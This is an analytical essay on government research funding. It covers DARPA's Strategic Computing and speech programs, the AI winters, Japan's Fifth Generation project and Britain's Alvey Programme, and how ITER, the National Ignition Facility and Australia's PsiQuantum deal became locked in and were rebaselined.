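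DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year program costing about $1 billion. Its intellectual leader, Robert Kahn, ran DARPA's computing office. He wanted to build a broad base of chips, computer designs and AI software, and let uses emerge from it. He thought it was futile to name particular applications in advance, according to Good Science Project, an organization that studies how governments fund research.

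DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, did not think Congress would pay for a "technology base". He wanted to tell legislators what new weapons or abilities a commander would get, with a target date for each and milestones along the way. Clinton Kelly, a DARPA manager, helped him to define three applications:

- **Pilot's Associate**, for the Air Force, would advise a fighter pilot and respond to spoken commands.
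- **Battle Management**, for the Navy, would help a fleet commander plan operations.
- **The Autonomous Land Vehicle**, for the Army, would drive itself on reconnaissance, even across a minefield.

Kahn gave way, and Cooper got the money. Planners also used the applications to set goals for basic research, such as recognizing a vocabulary of 10,000 spoken words in an office or 500 in a noisy place. But applications with deadlines had to start at once because Congress had paid for them, even though the computers they needed did not yet exist.

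Pilot's Associate is the best-documented example. Early studies divided the job among five expert systems, which would handle mission planning, the state of the aircraft, the surrounding situation, tactics and communication with the pilot. In 1986 DARPA awarded $13.2 million to a team led by Lockheed and $8.8 million to one led by McDonnell Aircraft. The companies agreed to pay half the development costs because they hoped the work would help them win the contract for the next Air Force fighter. The planners expected to need a computer that was about ten times as powerful as those available and small enough to fit in a cockpit.

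Lockheed ran the first major test in March 1988 in a simulated cockpit. The system diagnosed a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan when conditions changed, advised the pilot on evading an attack and released flares. It needed 180 minutes to do the computing for 30 minutes of flight, so it was six times too slow to keep up with a real flight. The project's managers did not regard this as a delay, because much of the software had not run on the fastest machines and they expected parallel computers, which divide a job among many processors, to make it fast enough from about 1990.

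The Air Force was pleased and asked for a version that could fly missions within three years. A second demonstration in November 1989 also went well, but by around 1991 it was clear that the system would not reach service. Several components had progressed on schedule. By 1987, for example, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had a program that recognized 1,000 spoken words with more than 90 percent accuracy, although in quieter conditions than a cockpit. This progress was not enough, because the complete system still had to work quickly and reliably in combat.

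The land vehicle was more visible. Martin Marietta, a defense contractor, built it near Denver, and from 1985 it followed a paved test road by itself, using a video camera and a laser scanner. In public demonstrations it covered several kilometers at around 10 kilometers an hour. This was an advance for robots, but the Army needed a scout that could cross open country under fire. Preparing for each demonstration also took engineers away from the harder research. The standard history, *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), discusses the vehicle in a section called "The Tyranny of the Demonstration". DARPA ended the project at the end of the decade. Battle Management did better, and the Navy's Pacific Fleet headquarters used some of its software.

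By then the people who had made the promises had left DARPA, Cooper in July 1985 and Kahn two months later. In November 1987 Jack Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, took over the computing office. Schwartz thought AI had made little fundamental progress and regarded expert systems as clever programming. He believed DARPA should fund technologies that were about to take off, and he did not think AI was one of them. He moved money toward parallel computing and made cuts to AI that the writer Pamela McCorduck described as deep and brutal. The parallel machines survived as the core of the government's supercomputing program in the 1990s.

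People who worked on the program still disagreed about its goals and achievements when Roland and Shiman interviewed them. DARPA had commissioned the history but withdrew its support before the book was finished. The director of its computing office at the time thought a favorable book would look like a whitewash and the agency's enemies would use an unfavorable one against it. The historians never got full access to DARPA's records and found many of their best documents in the attics and garages of former employees.

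### How cold were the AI winters?

Historians have raised two kinds of objection to the usual account, in which AI went through one "winter" in the 1970s, after the ALPAC and Lighthill reports, and another from the late 1980s.

Garvey accepts that both declines happened, but he notes that AI researchers themselves wrote most of the histories, usually from an American point of view. He also explains why the 1970s were so hard on the leading laboratories. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, recalled that researchers had promised DARPA too much, felt they could not promise less in the next proposal, and so promised more. When the agency lost patience, some of their contracts shrank from $2 million a year to almost nothing. In the same decade, DARPA declined to follow up its five-year Speech Understanding Research program.

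Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, goes further. He thinks the 1970s were a decade of steady growth, as the title of his *Communications of the ACM* article, "There Was No 'First AI Winter'", suggests. The best supporting figure, from his lecture slides, is that membership of SIGART, the ACM's special interest group on AI, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, or about 23 percent a year. SIGART's membership should not have nearly tripled in the five years after Lighthill's report if the report had frozen the whole field.

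However, students could join for a small subscription, so membership growth does not show how much grant money was available. SIGART also belonged to an American society, so its growth is weak evidence about Britain, where Lighthill's report had its direct effect. A summary of Haigh's views by TWiT, a podcast network, describes a funding "frost" at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon while the field as a whole kept growing. This fits Garvey's point about insiders, because the laboratories that lost the most money also trained many of the people who later recounted this history.

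Machine translation had a real winter in the 1970s, at least in the United States. One research directory listed 43 machine translation projects in 1966 and 29 in 1969, and federal support shrank much further. But machine translation was only one specialty, and its collapse is poor evidence of what happened in robotics or theorem proving.

Haigh does accept the second AI winter. In *Communications of the ACM*, he describes a 1980s bubble, inflated with government money and centered on expert systems, followed by a two-decade slump. He reports in *Between the Booms*, in the same magazine, that combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its 1986 peak, reached bottom around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s.

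Even this winter affected some groups much more than others. Start-ups lost their investors, and grants became harder to get, which left fewer openings for graduate students and young researchers. But Haigh found no sign that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left in large numbers. Companies kept writing rule-based software but called it "business logic". IBM made great progress in these years in its statistical work on speech and translation, which it did not call AI. Conference attendance somewhat exaggerates the fall in useful work, because people who avoided the label also avoided the conferences.

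### Did the reviews cause the cuts?

Nelson wrote in 1967 that the sponsors of machine translation had been losing hope, and cutting budgets, for four or five years. If so, ALPAC merely confirmed their decision. The committee printed a list of grants that makes it possible to check. Adding them up by agency gives these totals, in millions of dollars:

| Year | Air Force | CIA, to Georgetown | NSF |
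|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 1960 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1961 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 1962 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 1963 | 0.6 | None after March | 1.2 |
| 1964 | 2.0 | None | 1.5 |
| 1965 | 0.7 | None | 0.5 (to June) |

The Air Force figures are by fiscal year, and the NSF figures are by award date. The CIA's last payment, which covered the period to March 1963, appears under 1962.

Nelson was right about the CIA, which stopped paying Georgetown before ALPAC existed. The Air Force cut its spending by more than half between 1959 and 1962. Its spending jumped in 1964, the year its translation center began full operation, but Hutchins thinks that up to two thirds of the Air Force money may have gone to computer equipment. The NSF, however, more than tripled its grants between 1960 and 1964, and it was the agency that refused renewals after the report. Without ALPAC, the NSF would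 probably have continued funding for some years, even if the CIA and the Air Force had already made up their minds.

Hutchins also found that the commonly cited figure of $20 million for the whole effort is too high. It includes research in Britain, the cost of ALPAC, and linguistics work at the University of Pennsylvania that had little to do with translation. He puts American spending on machine translation research at $12 million to $13 million. The smaller figure weakens the usual view of the effort as an extravagant failure, though he agrees with the committee that the return was poor.

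In Britain, the council published Lighthill's survey and the replies to stimulate discussion among scientists before it decided how much to spend on AI and where. That order of events makes it likely that Lighthill influenced the decision. It does not show how much, because a council that asks an outsider to judge a field may already have doubts about it. The council's specialist reviewers could have turned down individual proposals without him, but they could not have given it a reason to doubt the field as a whole, as his survey did.

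No comparable review preceded the cuts at DARPA. Schwartz had written a skeptical essay on the limits of AI before he became head of the office, where he could act on his opinion. His first cuts were not a response to a failure of Pilot's Associate, since its first major test came four months after he arrived and went roughly to plan. The wider market probably mattered more. Conference attendance had peaked in 1986, and companies were finding that expert systems did less than their sellers had promised, which made a skeptic's case easier to accept. Cooper's three applications had persuaded Congress to start the program, but keeping one of them, Pilot's Associate, on schedule did not protect the funding for the research behind it.

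## Fixed-term AI programs and what followed them, 1971 to 1993

In a fixed-term program, the funder announces at the start how many years it will pay for and what the researchers should achieve by the end, and nobody assumes that it will renew the program. This should spare researchers unexpected cuts like those DARPA's AI laboratories faced in the late 1980s because a skeptic took over the office that funded them. DARPA's Speech Understanding Research program (1971 to 1976), Japan's Fifth Generation project (1982 to 1993) and Britain's Alvey Programme (1983 to 1988) all had fixed terms.

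### A numerical target for speech

In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted a computer that could understand continuous speech. Existing machines recognized single words and required speakers to pause between them. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), Roberts went ahead against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee under John Pierce, who had also chaired ALPAC. Roberts recalled Pierce saying the task was impossible.

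Roberts asked a panel led by Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University whether researchers could meet his requirements in three years. The panel said no, but thought five years and easier goals would give a good chance of success, according to Bill Woods of the research company Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN) in Science Applications Inc's *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975). Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to follow this with five more.

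Raj Reddy, who led the speech group at Carnegie Mellon, compared the panel's goals with the results of his group's best system, Harpy. The table below draws on Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* and, for the original request, on Woods.

| | Roberts's request | Panel's target | Harpy, 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 10,000 words | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Speakers | Any number | Many | Men and women |
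| Sentences misunderstood | – | Under 10% | 5% |
| Speed | Real time | A few times slower, on a very fast computer | About ten times faster than the target |
| Time allowed | Three years | Five years | Five years |

The panel also allowed an artificial grammar and a single subject, so the machine did not have to handle everything a person might say. Newell, Reddy and Woods sat on the panel, and their laboratories then received contracts to meet the goals they had helped set.

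### How Harpy passed

Carnegie Mellon built several trial systems and expected to throw most of them away. Hearsay-I, from 1972, used separate modules for sounds, grammar and meaning. Dragon, which James Baker demonstrated in 1974, used a statistical model instead and searched every possible path through a network of sounds and words. It was more accurate than Hearsay-I but five to ten times slower.

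Harpy combined features of both. Its designers compiled the pronunciations of every permitted sentence into one network in advance. As a sentence came in, the program kept only the paths close to the best match so far. This method, known as beam search, saved a great deal of computing. The group demonstrated Harpy on 8 September 1976. Reddy called Harpy one of the few cases in AI of a five-year prediction that came true on time and within budget.

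The other groups did less well. Wayne Lea, whom the military services hired in 1977 to review the program, thought BBN and the Systems Development Corporation (SDC) had tried to handle a larger part of ordinary English. He explains in *Contributions of Speech Science to the Technology of Man-Machine Voice Interactions* that this wider scope and their longer-range research left them too little time to test and tune their systems. The National Research Council reports that nobody ever tested the system SDC built with the Stanford Research Institute (SRI).

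### The dispute over the test

In 1971, DARPA had not worked out how it would test the systems. The groups chose different subjects and grammars, so their scores were hard to compare. Carnegie Mellon's other main system, Hearsay-II, misunderstood 16 percent of sentences with the simple grammar that Harpy used and 26 percent with a more complex one. A group that chose a harder language could therefore score worse with an equally good machine. Lea wanted a common task or a measure of difficulty to settle whether a score of 50 percent on a hard task was better than 95 percent on an easy one.

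Major Dave Carlstrom, who managed the program for DARPA, told the 1975 workshop that he had pushed the groups to share a second test subject. That plan ended when the program's budget was cut, by 20 percent according to one participant. Carlstrom had also told the groups to choose subjects closer to military needs, and he admitted that his instructions had pulled them in too many directions.

Harpy met the panel's target, and its critics could not fairly hold it to a harder test afterward. Their better argument was that meeting the target was little evidence that the method would extend to ordinary speech. Reddy acknowledged that Harpy depended on a predefined set of sentences, and that its memory requirements made it hard to extend to vocabularies of over 10,000 words. In a separate test on strings of digits, the error rate rose from 2 percent to 7 percent when the system had to handle 20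 speakers without adjusting to each voice. Over the telephone it reached 11 percent.

### Why DARPA stopped anyway

DARPA ended the program in 1976 and did not fund the second five years. Some DARPA managers believed the program had missed its objectives. J.C.R. Licklider, a former head of the computing office, said that it had met its main objectives but had not produced "a conspicuously good demonstrable device", and that the field was not ready for a push toward a workable system.

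The 1975 minutes suggest that the test result had less influence than either side assumed. Ten months before the Harpy demonstration, Carlstrom told the workshop that DARPA would probably not keep funding speech research at the same level in fiscal 1977, because that year's budget was "already on the books". Fiscal 1977 began three weeks after the demonstration, so even a perfect score would have come too late to change that year's funding.

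Carlstrom hoped other agencies would share the cost, but their representatives were hard to persuade. Bruno Beek, from an Air Force laboratory, said his side had found no application that would justify the work. Donald Christy of the Naval Electronics Laboratory worried that managers might ask why a team with a working system still needed research money.

DARPA returned to large-scale speech research in 1984 as part of Strategic Computing. Carnegie Mellon, BBN, SRI and MIT took part again, but this time managers and researchers agreed in advance on how to measure the results. Yearly tests on common material helped good methods spread quickly, though critics thought they also narrowed the range of approaches.

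### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had much broader aims. In 1982, after three years of study, the government and private companies set up an institute, ICOT, to run the project. Shapiro (1992), a computer scientist who had reported on the project in its first year, quoted his early description of its goals. The researchers would develop hardware and software for the next decade's major computer applications, which the Japanese called "knowledge information processing". They would also do original research and share it abroad, to answer the accusation that Japan only exploited other countries' ideas.

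*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that the project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and employed about 100 young engineers. The engineers relied on logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. They hoped to make logic programs run fast on parallel computers.

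By 1992 ICOT had a parallel computer, a logic programming language for it and a complete operating system called PIMOS. Shapiro thought the institute had reached its technological goals. He and other supporters had also hoped that after ten years logic programming would be clearly superior and commercial products well on their way, but ICOT's applications showed only that the approach was practical.

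In effect, the goal had narrowed from computers for the next decade's major applications to a working demonstration of one way to build and program them. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, the German AI researcher Bibel (1992) blamed the public for mistaking a vision of knowledge engineering for the project's final target. The public's reading had some basis, since Shapiro's 1982 report described systems for major applications as the "ultimate goal".

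MITI heard the evaluations at a workshop in June 1992, where one logic programming specialist after another praised the project and asked the two ministry officials present to keep ICOT open. Shapiro compared the event to "psychological warfare" against the officials. The reviewers were hardly neutral. Tick, for example, disclosed in *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) that he had spent a year at ICOT on an American grant.

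Their criticisms therefore carry more weight than their praise. Most speakers thought the project's software would matter more in the long run than its hardware, and some called the heavy spending on hardware a mistake. They agreed that the software had reached fewer people because it ran only on ICOT's own machines. Bibel admired the gains from parallel computing but put the economic impact at "probably close to zero". He considered economic impact the wrong measure for basic research and expected large benefits later.

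The project was due to finish in March 1992. The ministry allowed one more year to complete and evaluate the work, and closed the project in March 1993.

### Britain's Alvey Programme

The British government set up a committee under John Alvey in 1982, at the request of the information technology industry, which was worried about foreign competition. Ministers responded in April 1983 by announcing a five-year program that would cost £350 million, according to Hansard (1983), the official record of Parliament. Two government departments and a research council paid about £200 million of this, and the participating companies paid the rest.

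Companies and universities worked together on "pre-competitive" research, which was at too early a stage for firms to turn into rival products. It covered software engineering, advanced chips, how people interact with computers, and AI systems that used specialist knowledge. Keliher (1987), in *Policy-Making in Information Technology*, asked why a government that favored competition and disliked "picking winners" had paid rivals to cooperate on a few chosen technologies. That mismatch probably made the program harder to renew once the alarm over Japan had faded.

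Discussion of a successor to Alvey began early. In October 1985, the minister John Butcher told the House of Commons that researchers were still forming their views and that the government would also consider European plans (Hansard, 1985). The IT86 committee worked on proposals during 1986, but a new team of ministers then took over the Department of Trade and Industry and rewrote its research policy. The department kept an information technology directorate, and Britain took part in Esprit, the European Community's research program, but it did not repeat Alvey on the same scale.

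The government also planned to evaluate the program as it ran. Guy and Georghiou (1989) explained the aims and lessons of this approach in *Real-time evaluation and the management of mission-oriented research*. Even so, the main evaluation, Guy's *Evaluation of the Alvey programme for advanced information technology* (1991), appeared three years after the program's scheduled end. The National Audit Office published *The Alvey Programme for Advanced Information Technology* (1988) three months before that end, when the new research policy was already in place.

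### What the programs left behind

| | Speech Understanding Research | Fifth Generation | Alvey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $15 million | ¥54 billion | £350 million |
| Planned term | 5 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| People | Speech researchers, some of whom later founded a company | About 100 young engineers | Company and university teams |
| Software | Harpy, Dragon, Hearsay-II | PIMOS and a logic programming language | Many separate projects |
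| Later programs | Strategic Computing, from 1984 | One extra year | A new directorate; Esprit |

Speech Understanding Research, the cheapest of the three programs, has the clearest commercial legacy. James and Janet Baker worked on speech as students at Carnegie Mellon, took their statistical methods to IBM in 1975, and founded Dragon Systems in 1982. DARPA contracts supported the company from 1986. In July 1997 it released a dictation program for continuous speech with a vocabulary of 23,000 words, more than twice what Roberts had first requested. The release came about 23 years after his original three-year deadline, which would have fallen in 1974.

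Baker's program was slower than Harpy, and its reliance on statistics was unusual at Carnegie Mellon. A funder that had kept only the winner of the final test might have dropped the work that led most directly to a product. Hearsay-II's design also proved useful outside speech recognition. Its modules posted partial answers to a shared store called a blackboard, and researchers reused this design to study protein crystals and interpret images, as Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues describe in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*.

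The Fifth Generation project left more finished software but fewer people who could run it. MITI agreed to distribute the software free, in line with the original aim of sharing results abroad. Shapiro warned that without ICOT's support the software would "simply die". Alvey's effects are the hardest to isolate, because it funded many firms and universities that also had other funders.

### Does a planned end limit the damage?

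A government that has planned a program's end can close it without a damning report to justify the decision. Japan's project had little commercial success, but it closed without being cancelled. American speech research regained large-scale funding after eight years, while the NSF stayed away from machine translation for almost two decades after ALPAC. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of a fixed term, since the speech researchers also benefited from the alarm over Japan that led to Strategic Computing. The planned end also did not protect the speech program's reputation, because some DARPA managers still regarded it as a failure.

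The objection to a fixed term is that it breaks up teams just as their work becomes useful. In 1975 Woods told the workshop that the push to meet the target had left too little time for evaluation and for smaller, practical applications. Reddy expected to publish no detailed papers until spring 1977, after the program had ended. Another participant complained that almost none of the progress reports from the first three years had reached the Pentagon's document center. Carlstrom compared the program to a mission to fetch moon rocks and saw a case for another year to study them.

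Some of the dispersal was useful, since the Bakers took their knowledge with them. ICOT's software was harder to use elsewhere because it needed special machines and better documentation.

All three governments also decided much of what would happen next before they had the final evaluation. A final test at least a year before the money ran out would have given officials results they could use in those decisions.

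Modest funding after the deadline would have addressed much of the objection about lost teams. In 1992 Shapiro proposed about 50 research grants of ¥10 million a year for groups that wanted to use ICOT's software, in addition to work to make the software run on ordinary computers. The grants would have cost about ¥500 million a year, roughly a tenth of the project's average annual budget. Shapiro was a specialist in the field that would have received the money.

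## Projects too costly to leave: ITER, the National Ignition Facility and PsiQuantum

Japan's trade ministry could close the Fifth Generation project on schedule because the project had no foreign partners and left behind little more than software. ITER is harder to close because it is a half-built reactor that belongs to seven partners. A project is locked in when leaving it would be more expensive or more politically damaging than continuing. When such a project misses its date, officials usually keep it and set a new official schedule and cost, which is called rebaselining.

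ITER, an international fusion reactor under construction in southern France, has pushed back its schedule three times. The National Ignition Facility, an American laser, missed its main deadline, for fusion ignition, in 2012 and achieved ignition ten years later. Australia's stake in PsiQuantum, a quantum computing company, dates only from 2024.

### How a project becomes hard to leave

Suppose a government values a machine at $12 billion and agrees to build it for $10 billion. After spending $9 billion, it learns that finishing will take another $6 billion. It would never have agreed to pay $15 billion, but it can't recover the $9 billion, so it makes sense to spend $6 billion more for a machine worth $12 billion. If it spends that $6 billion and then learns that it needs another $6 billion, carrying on will make sense again. A series of reasonable decisions can therefore cost far more than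 the machine is worth. The best protection is to compare each new estimate with the earlier ones, because if those were all too low, the latest probably is too.

Partners make a project harder to leave. They may have agreed that anyone who withdraws must pay a penalty. If the penalty is $3 billion, the government in the example should finish the machine even if its value falls to $4 billion, because finishing would lose $2 billion, less than the penalty. Partners may also contribute parts instead of cash, and a magnet built in one country is useless without the vessel built in another. Officials who withdraw must also announce a failure, whereas if they accept a new schedule, that risk passes to their successors.

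Rebaselining begins when managers accept that the official date cannot be met. They draw up a new schedule and cost estimate, outside experts check them, and the project's governing body adopts them. Each government then asks its legislature for the extra money. This is sensible, because engineers need a schedule they can follow. But managers then report progress against the new plan, so they can accurately report a project as on time even if it is ten years behind its original schedule.

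### ITER's four schedules

ITER is a tokamak designed to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, but it will not generate electricity. The project was conceived in 1985, according to Physics World, and construction began in 2010. The European Union is paying almost half of the cost, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are splitting the rest equally.

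| Official plan | First operation | Full magnetic energy | Start with deuterium-tritium fuel | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | – | – | About €5 billion to build |
| 2010 | 2019 | – | 2027 | About €15 billion |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2033 | 2035 | About €4 billion more |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2036 | 2039 | €5 billion more |

ITER must burn deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen, to reach its power target, so the fourth column matters most. *The ITER Project* (Barabaschi, 2024), prepared for journalists by ITER's director-general, compares the last two plans. The deuterium-tritium date moved from 2035 to 2039 in the eight years between the plans, a slip of half a year per year. In 2024 the new date was 15 years away. If it keeps slipping at that rate, ITER will burn the fuel in 2054, 30 years after the 2024 plan.

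First operation slipped faster, by nine years in the eight years between the 2016 and 2024 plans. ITER says the two plans cannot be directly compared, according to World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline*. This is fair for first operation, because ITER redefined it. The 2016 plan called for a brief test at low energy, followed by years of further assembly. Under the 2024 plan, ITER will start with a more complete machine and do 27 months of research. But the deuterium-tritium dates can be compared, because that milestone is much the same in both plans.

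Barabaschi said in 2024 that the ITER project had made clear publicly since October 2020 that it could not reach first operation in 2025, as Gizmodo reported. But the 2016 plan, which set that date, remained the official reference for almost four more years. In late 2023 each member nominated five experts to evaluate a replacement plan, according to World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline to be submitted in June*. Managers took the new plan to the ITER Council, the governing body, in June 2024, then used it as a working reference while the members studied the cost.

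ITER's *New baseline to prioritize robust start to exploitation* attributes the delay mainly to the pandemic and to repairs on key components. Alain Becoulet, a senior ITER scientist, gave a longer list of causes, including late deliveries, quality problems, trouble with the regulator and "unrealistic plans". If the plans were unrealistic, part of the delay was already in them when the Council approved them, and neither more money nor better engineering would have removed it.

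Outsiders cannot properly check the cost of the delay. The extra €5 billion covers only the central ITER Organization, and the members were still reviewing that figure when Barabaschi announced it. Members make most of their contributions as finished components, and most member governments do not have to publish what those components cost. If the members split the €5 billion the way they split construction costs, the United States and each of the other smaller partners would owe about €450 million.

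The delay brought some improvements. ITER will line the reactor with tungsten, which suits future power plants better than the beryllium it had planned to use, and it will test some of the magnets at very low temperature. But Barabaschi also told journalists that the old plan's first operation, which had been the project's headline milestone for eight years, would have had "minimal scientific value".

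### The United States leaves and returns

Congress ordered the Energy Department out of ITER in 1998, two years after it restructured fusion as a science program. Leaving was easy because the partners had a design but no site or building. The American commitment covered only the design phase, which ended that July, and Congress provided enough money to settle the remaining obligations, according to Rowberg.

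President George W. Bush announced in January 2003 that the United States would rejoin ITER, and the seven members signed the ITER Agreement in November 2006. The agreement made leaving much harder. The European Union, as host, cannot withdraw at all, and the other members could not withdraw for the first ten years. A member that leaves still owes its full share of the construction cost, and one that leaves once the reactor is running must also help pay to dismantle it. By the time the 2016 plan delayed first operation by another six years, the United States had little to gain from formal withdrawal.

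Congress could also keep the United States in ITER without paying what it owed. For fiscal 2008 it provided only a small fraction of the money the Energy Department had requested for the project. The other partners could complain, but they could not make Congress appropriate money. The agreement therefore constrained American diplomats more than legislators, and the main penalty for default was damage to the country's reputation as a partner.

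In the long run, Congress mostly paid for ITER. GAO found that the project received about 30 percent of the Energy Department's fusion science budget from fiscal 2013 through 2023, an average of $163 million a year, or about $1.8 billion in all. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* (2026), ITER and two American research facilities together received about 70 percent of the budget from fiscal 2020 to 2023.

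Everything else, including the research on materials and breeding blankets that a power plant would need, had to share the remaining 30 percent. In 2020, the department's advisers recommended expanding this research rapidly. Lock-in can therefore slow research that did not contribute to the project's delay.

In return, the United States gets access to the results of the whole machine for about a tenth of the cost, which is a good bargain if the results arrive in time to be useful. In an industry survey that GAO cites, 22 of 35 fusion companies expected to deliver power to the grid between 2030 and 2035, before ITER burns its main fuel. If those companies are right, ITER's most important results will come too late to help them. The industry's record of missed dates suggests that many are wrong, in which case ITER could still be valuable in 2039. Barabaschi declined to comment on the companies'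 schedules.

### The ignition deadline

The National Ignition Facility is at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons design lab in California. Its 192 laser beams compress a tiny capsule of fusion fuel until it burns. In 1990 a federal advisory committee hoped for laser-fusion ignition before 2000. Instead, in 2000 the Energy Department was resetting the project's budget and schedule, after its estimated cost had risen from about $2 billion to more than $3 billion. Engineers finished building the facility in 2009.

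The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, ran a campaign to reach ignition at the National Ignition Facility by the end of fiscal 2012. Computer simulations had suggested that the facility's laser was powerful enough, but when the campaign ended on 30 September 2012, the best experiments had fallen well short of ignition.

Congressional appropriators had told the NNSA that if it missed the ignition deadline, it must report on what was blocking ignition, how it would proceed, and what the failure meant for the weapons program. That December, the agency replied that it was too early to tell whether the laser could reach ignition at all. It replaced the deadline with a three-year program to find out why the experiments did not match the simulations, and gave more of the laser's time to other weapons research. In 2016 the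 agency's reviewers were still asking whether the laser could reach ignition in its existing form.

In August 2021 a shot released about 70 percent as much energy as the laser had delivered to the target. On 5 December 2022, ten years after the deadline, the laser delivered about 2 megajoules and the fuel released about 3, the first time a fusion experiment had passed breakeven. The facility has since repeated the result several times. The shot was a scientific success but still a long way from a power plant, because each burn lasts less than a billionth of a second and the laser draws far more electricity from the grid than the fuel releases.

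### Did the weapons mission keep the laser running?

The National Ignition Facility exists mainly for stockpile stewardship, keeping nuclear weapons reliable without exploding them. The United States has not tested a weapon since 1992, so its scientists rely on simulations, which they need to check against experiments at extreme temperatures and pressures. The laser could provide those experiments whether or not the fuel ignited. In 2012 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) could therefore admit that it did not know when ignition would come and still justify its budget.

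Livermore had also been planning a power plant based on the laser, called Laser Inertial Fusion Energy, which depended on ignition and had no military use. The laboratory closed that project within about two years of the missed deadline but kept the laser running. The comparison is rough, but both projects relied on the same science at the same laboratory, so the laser's military use probably explains much of why it survived.

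The weapons mission may not be the only reason the National Ignition Facility survived missing its ignition target. The laser was finished and worked as designed, while the power plant was only a design. Closing the facility would have meant writing off more than $3 billion and eliminating many jobs at Livermore. Ignition was also a goal of the weapons program, since it would let scientists study conditions close to those inside a weapon, so the agency could keep pursuing it as part of its mission. A laser built only for energy research would probably have faced much deeper cuts, as magnetic fusion had in the 1980s.

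### Australia's stake in PsiQuantum

PsiQuantum, a California company founded by Australians, is trying to build a quantum computer that uses particles of light. On 30 April 2024 the Australian and Queensland governments announced a package of A$940 million (US$620 million) for a computer in Brisbane. Each government planned to contribute half, through a mix of grants, loans and shares (Sato, Zonca and colleagues, 2024, *Australia signs deal worth almost $1b with PsiQuantum*).

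The federal half of PsiQuantum's public funding consists of US$125 million in shares (A$189.5 million, according to Startup Daily's *I Psi-ed with my EOI*) and loans of A$200 million and A$75 million, with no grants. The company pays interest on the smaller loan only if it defaults, according to *Govt loan untouched as PsiQuantum capital raise incomplete* (2024), from the technology news site InnovationAus. Queensland also bought US$125 million in shares, which leaves about A$280 million of its half for loans and grants.

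Neither government paid all the money at once. By November 2024 PsiQuantum had not met the conditions for either the equity or the loans in the federal package. Those conditions included raising more private money. According to InnovationAus' *Australia does the heavy lifting in $1.2b PsiQuantum raise*, by February 2025 the company had received the federal equity investment as a note that would later convert into shares, but had not yet drawn the loans.

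It was unclear when PsiQuantum had promised a finished computer. The company announced "an aggressive plan to have the site operational by the end of 2027". Until then, its goal had been an error-corrected machine by 2029, according to Optics & Photonics News' *Australia Bets Big on PsiQuantum*. Some press coverage, such as that in Information Age, a magazine for Australian computing professionals, took 2027 as the date for a finished computer. But the company also said in 2024 that it would deliver its first commercial machine in less than six years, according to InnovationAus' *Canberra loans California's PsiQuantum at least $200m*, which would mean by 2030.

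In July 2026 PsiQuantum's Australian media director said that the site would be running by 2027 and that the company would switch on the computer by 2030. Emails released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) show that officials put the same dates in their minister's briefing. These dates were consistent with the literal wording of the 2024 announcement, but for anyone who had expected a working computer in 2027, the schedule had slipped by three years in little more than two.

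The site date is now in doubt too. In March 2025 the project's engineers expected construction to start later that year and take until the end of 2027. By December 2025 the company had ordered the cooling plant, one of the slowest parts to make, but had not broken ground. In May 2026 it moved the project from Brisbane Airport, where it had run into engineering difficulties, to Moreton Bay, 28 kilometers away. The government package did not change, according to Capital Brief's *PsiQuantum dumps Brisbane airport plan in favour of new site*. PsiQuantum (2026) planned a formal groundbreaking for June, which would leave about 18 months before the end of 2027 for work the engineers had expected to take about two years.

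PsiQuantum started building in Chicago before it broke ground in Brisbane. In the week of the move it also signed a letter of intent for US$100 million from the US Commerce Department. In October 2026 the Pentagon offered it a conditional loan of up to US$150 million for prototypes (Dina 2026, *PsiQuantum loan*). The American money makes the company less likely to fail, which protects Australia's shares, but it also gives the company less reason to put Brisbane first.

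### Who could check the promise

The deal began with an unsolicited proposal in November 2022. While officials were negotiating with PsiQuantum, they also confidentially invited 21 quantum companies to show whether they could offer something comparable. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Post Implementation Review* (2025), an internal audit led by the consultancy McGrathNicol, judged the department's process appropriate but found that it could have planned this market test better. The auditors reviewed how officials had reached their advice but did not assess whether the technical and financial analysis behind it was right, so the audit provides no evidence about whether 2027 was realistic.

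The federal opposition asked the national audit office to investigate the PsiQuantum investment in 2024, but the investigation did not go ahead, according to Startup Daily. The audit office later took up a narrower question, the rising cost of the main due diligence contract, InnovationAus reported. When the Senate demanded documents about the deal, the government withheld some and heavily redacted others (iTnews, *PsiQuantum transparency bid draws an eleventh-hour blank*).

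The schedule is also secret. On 2 December 2025 PsiQuantum emailed the governments "proposed updated Milestone lists" and asked for comments before a committee meeting the following week. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released the emails separately, with the milestones blacked out. ITER's members published their old and new dates, but if Australia has reset its project's schedule, the public cannot see by how much.

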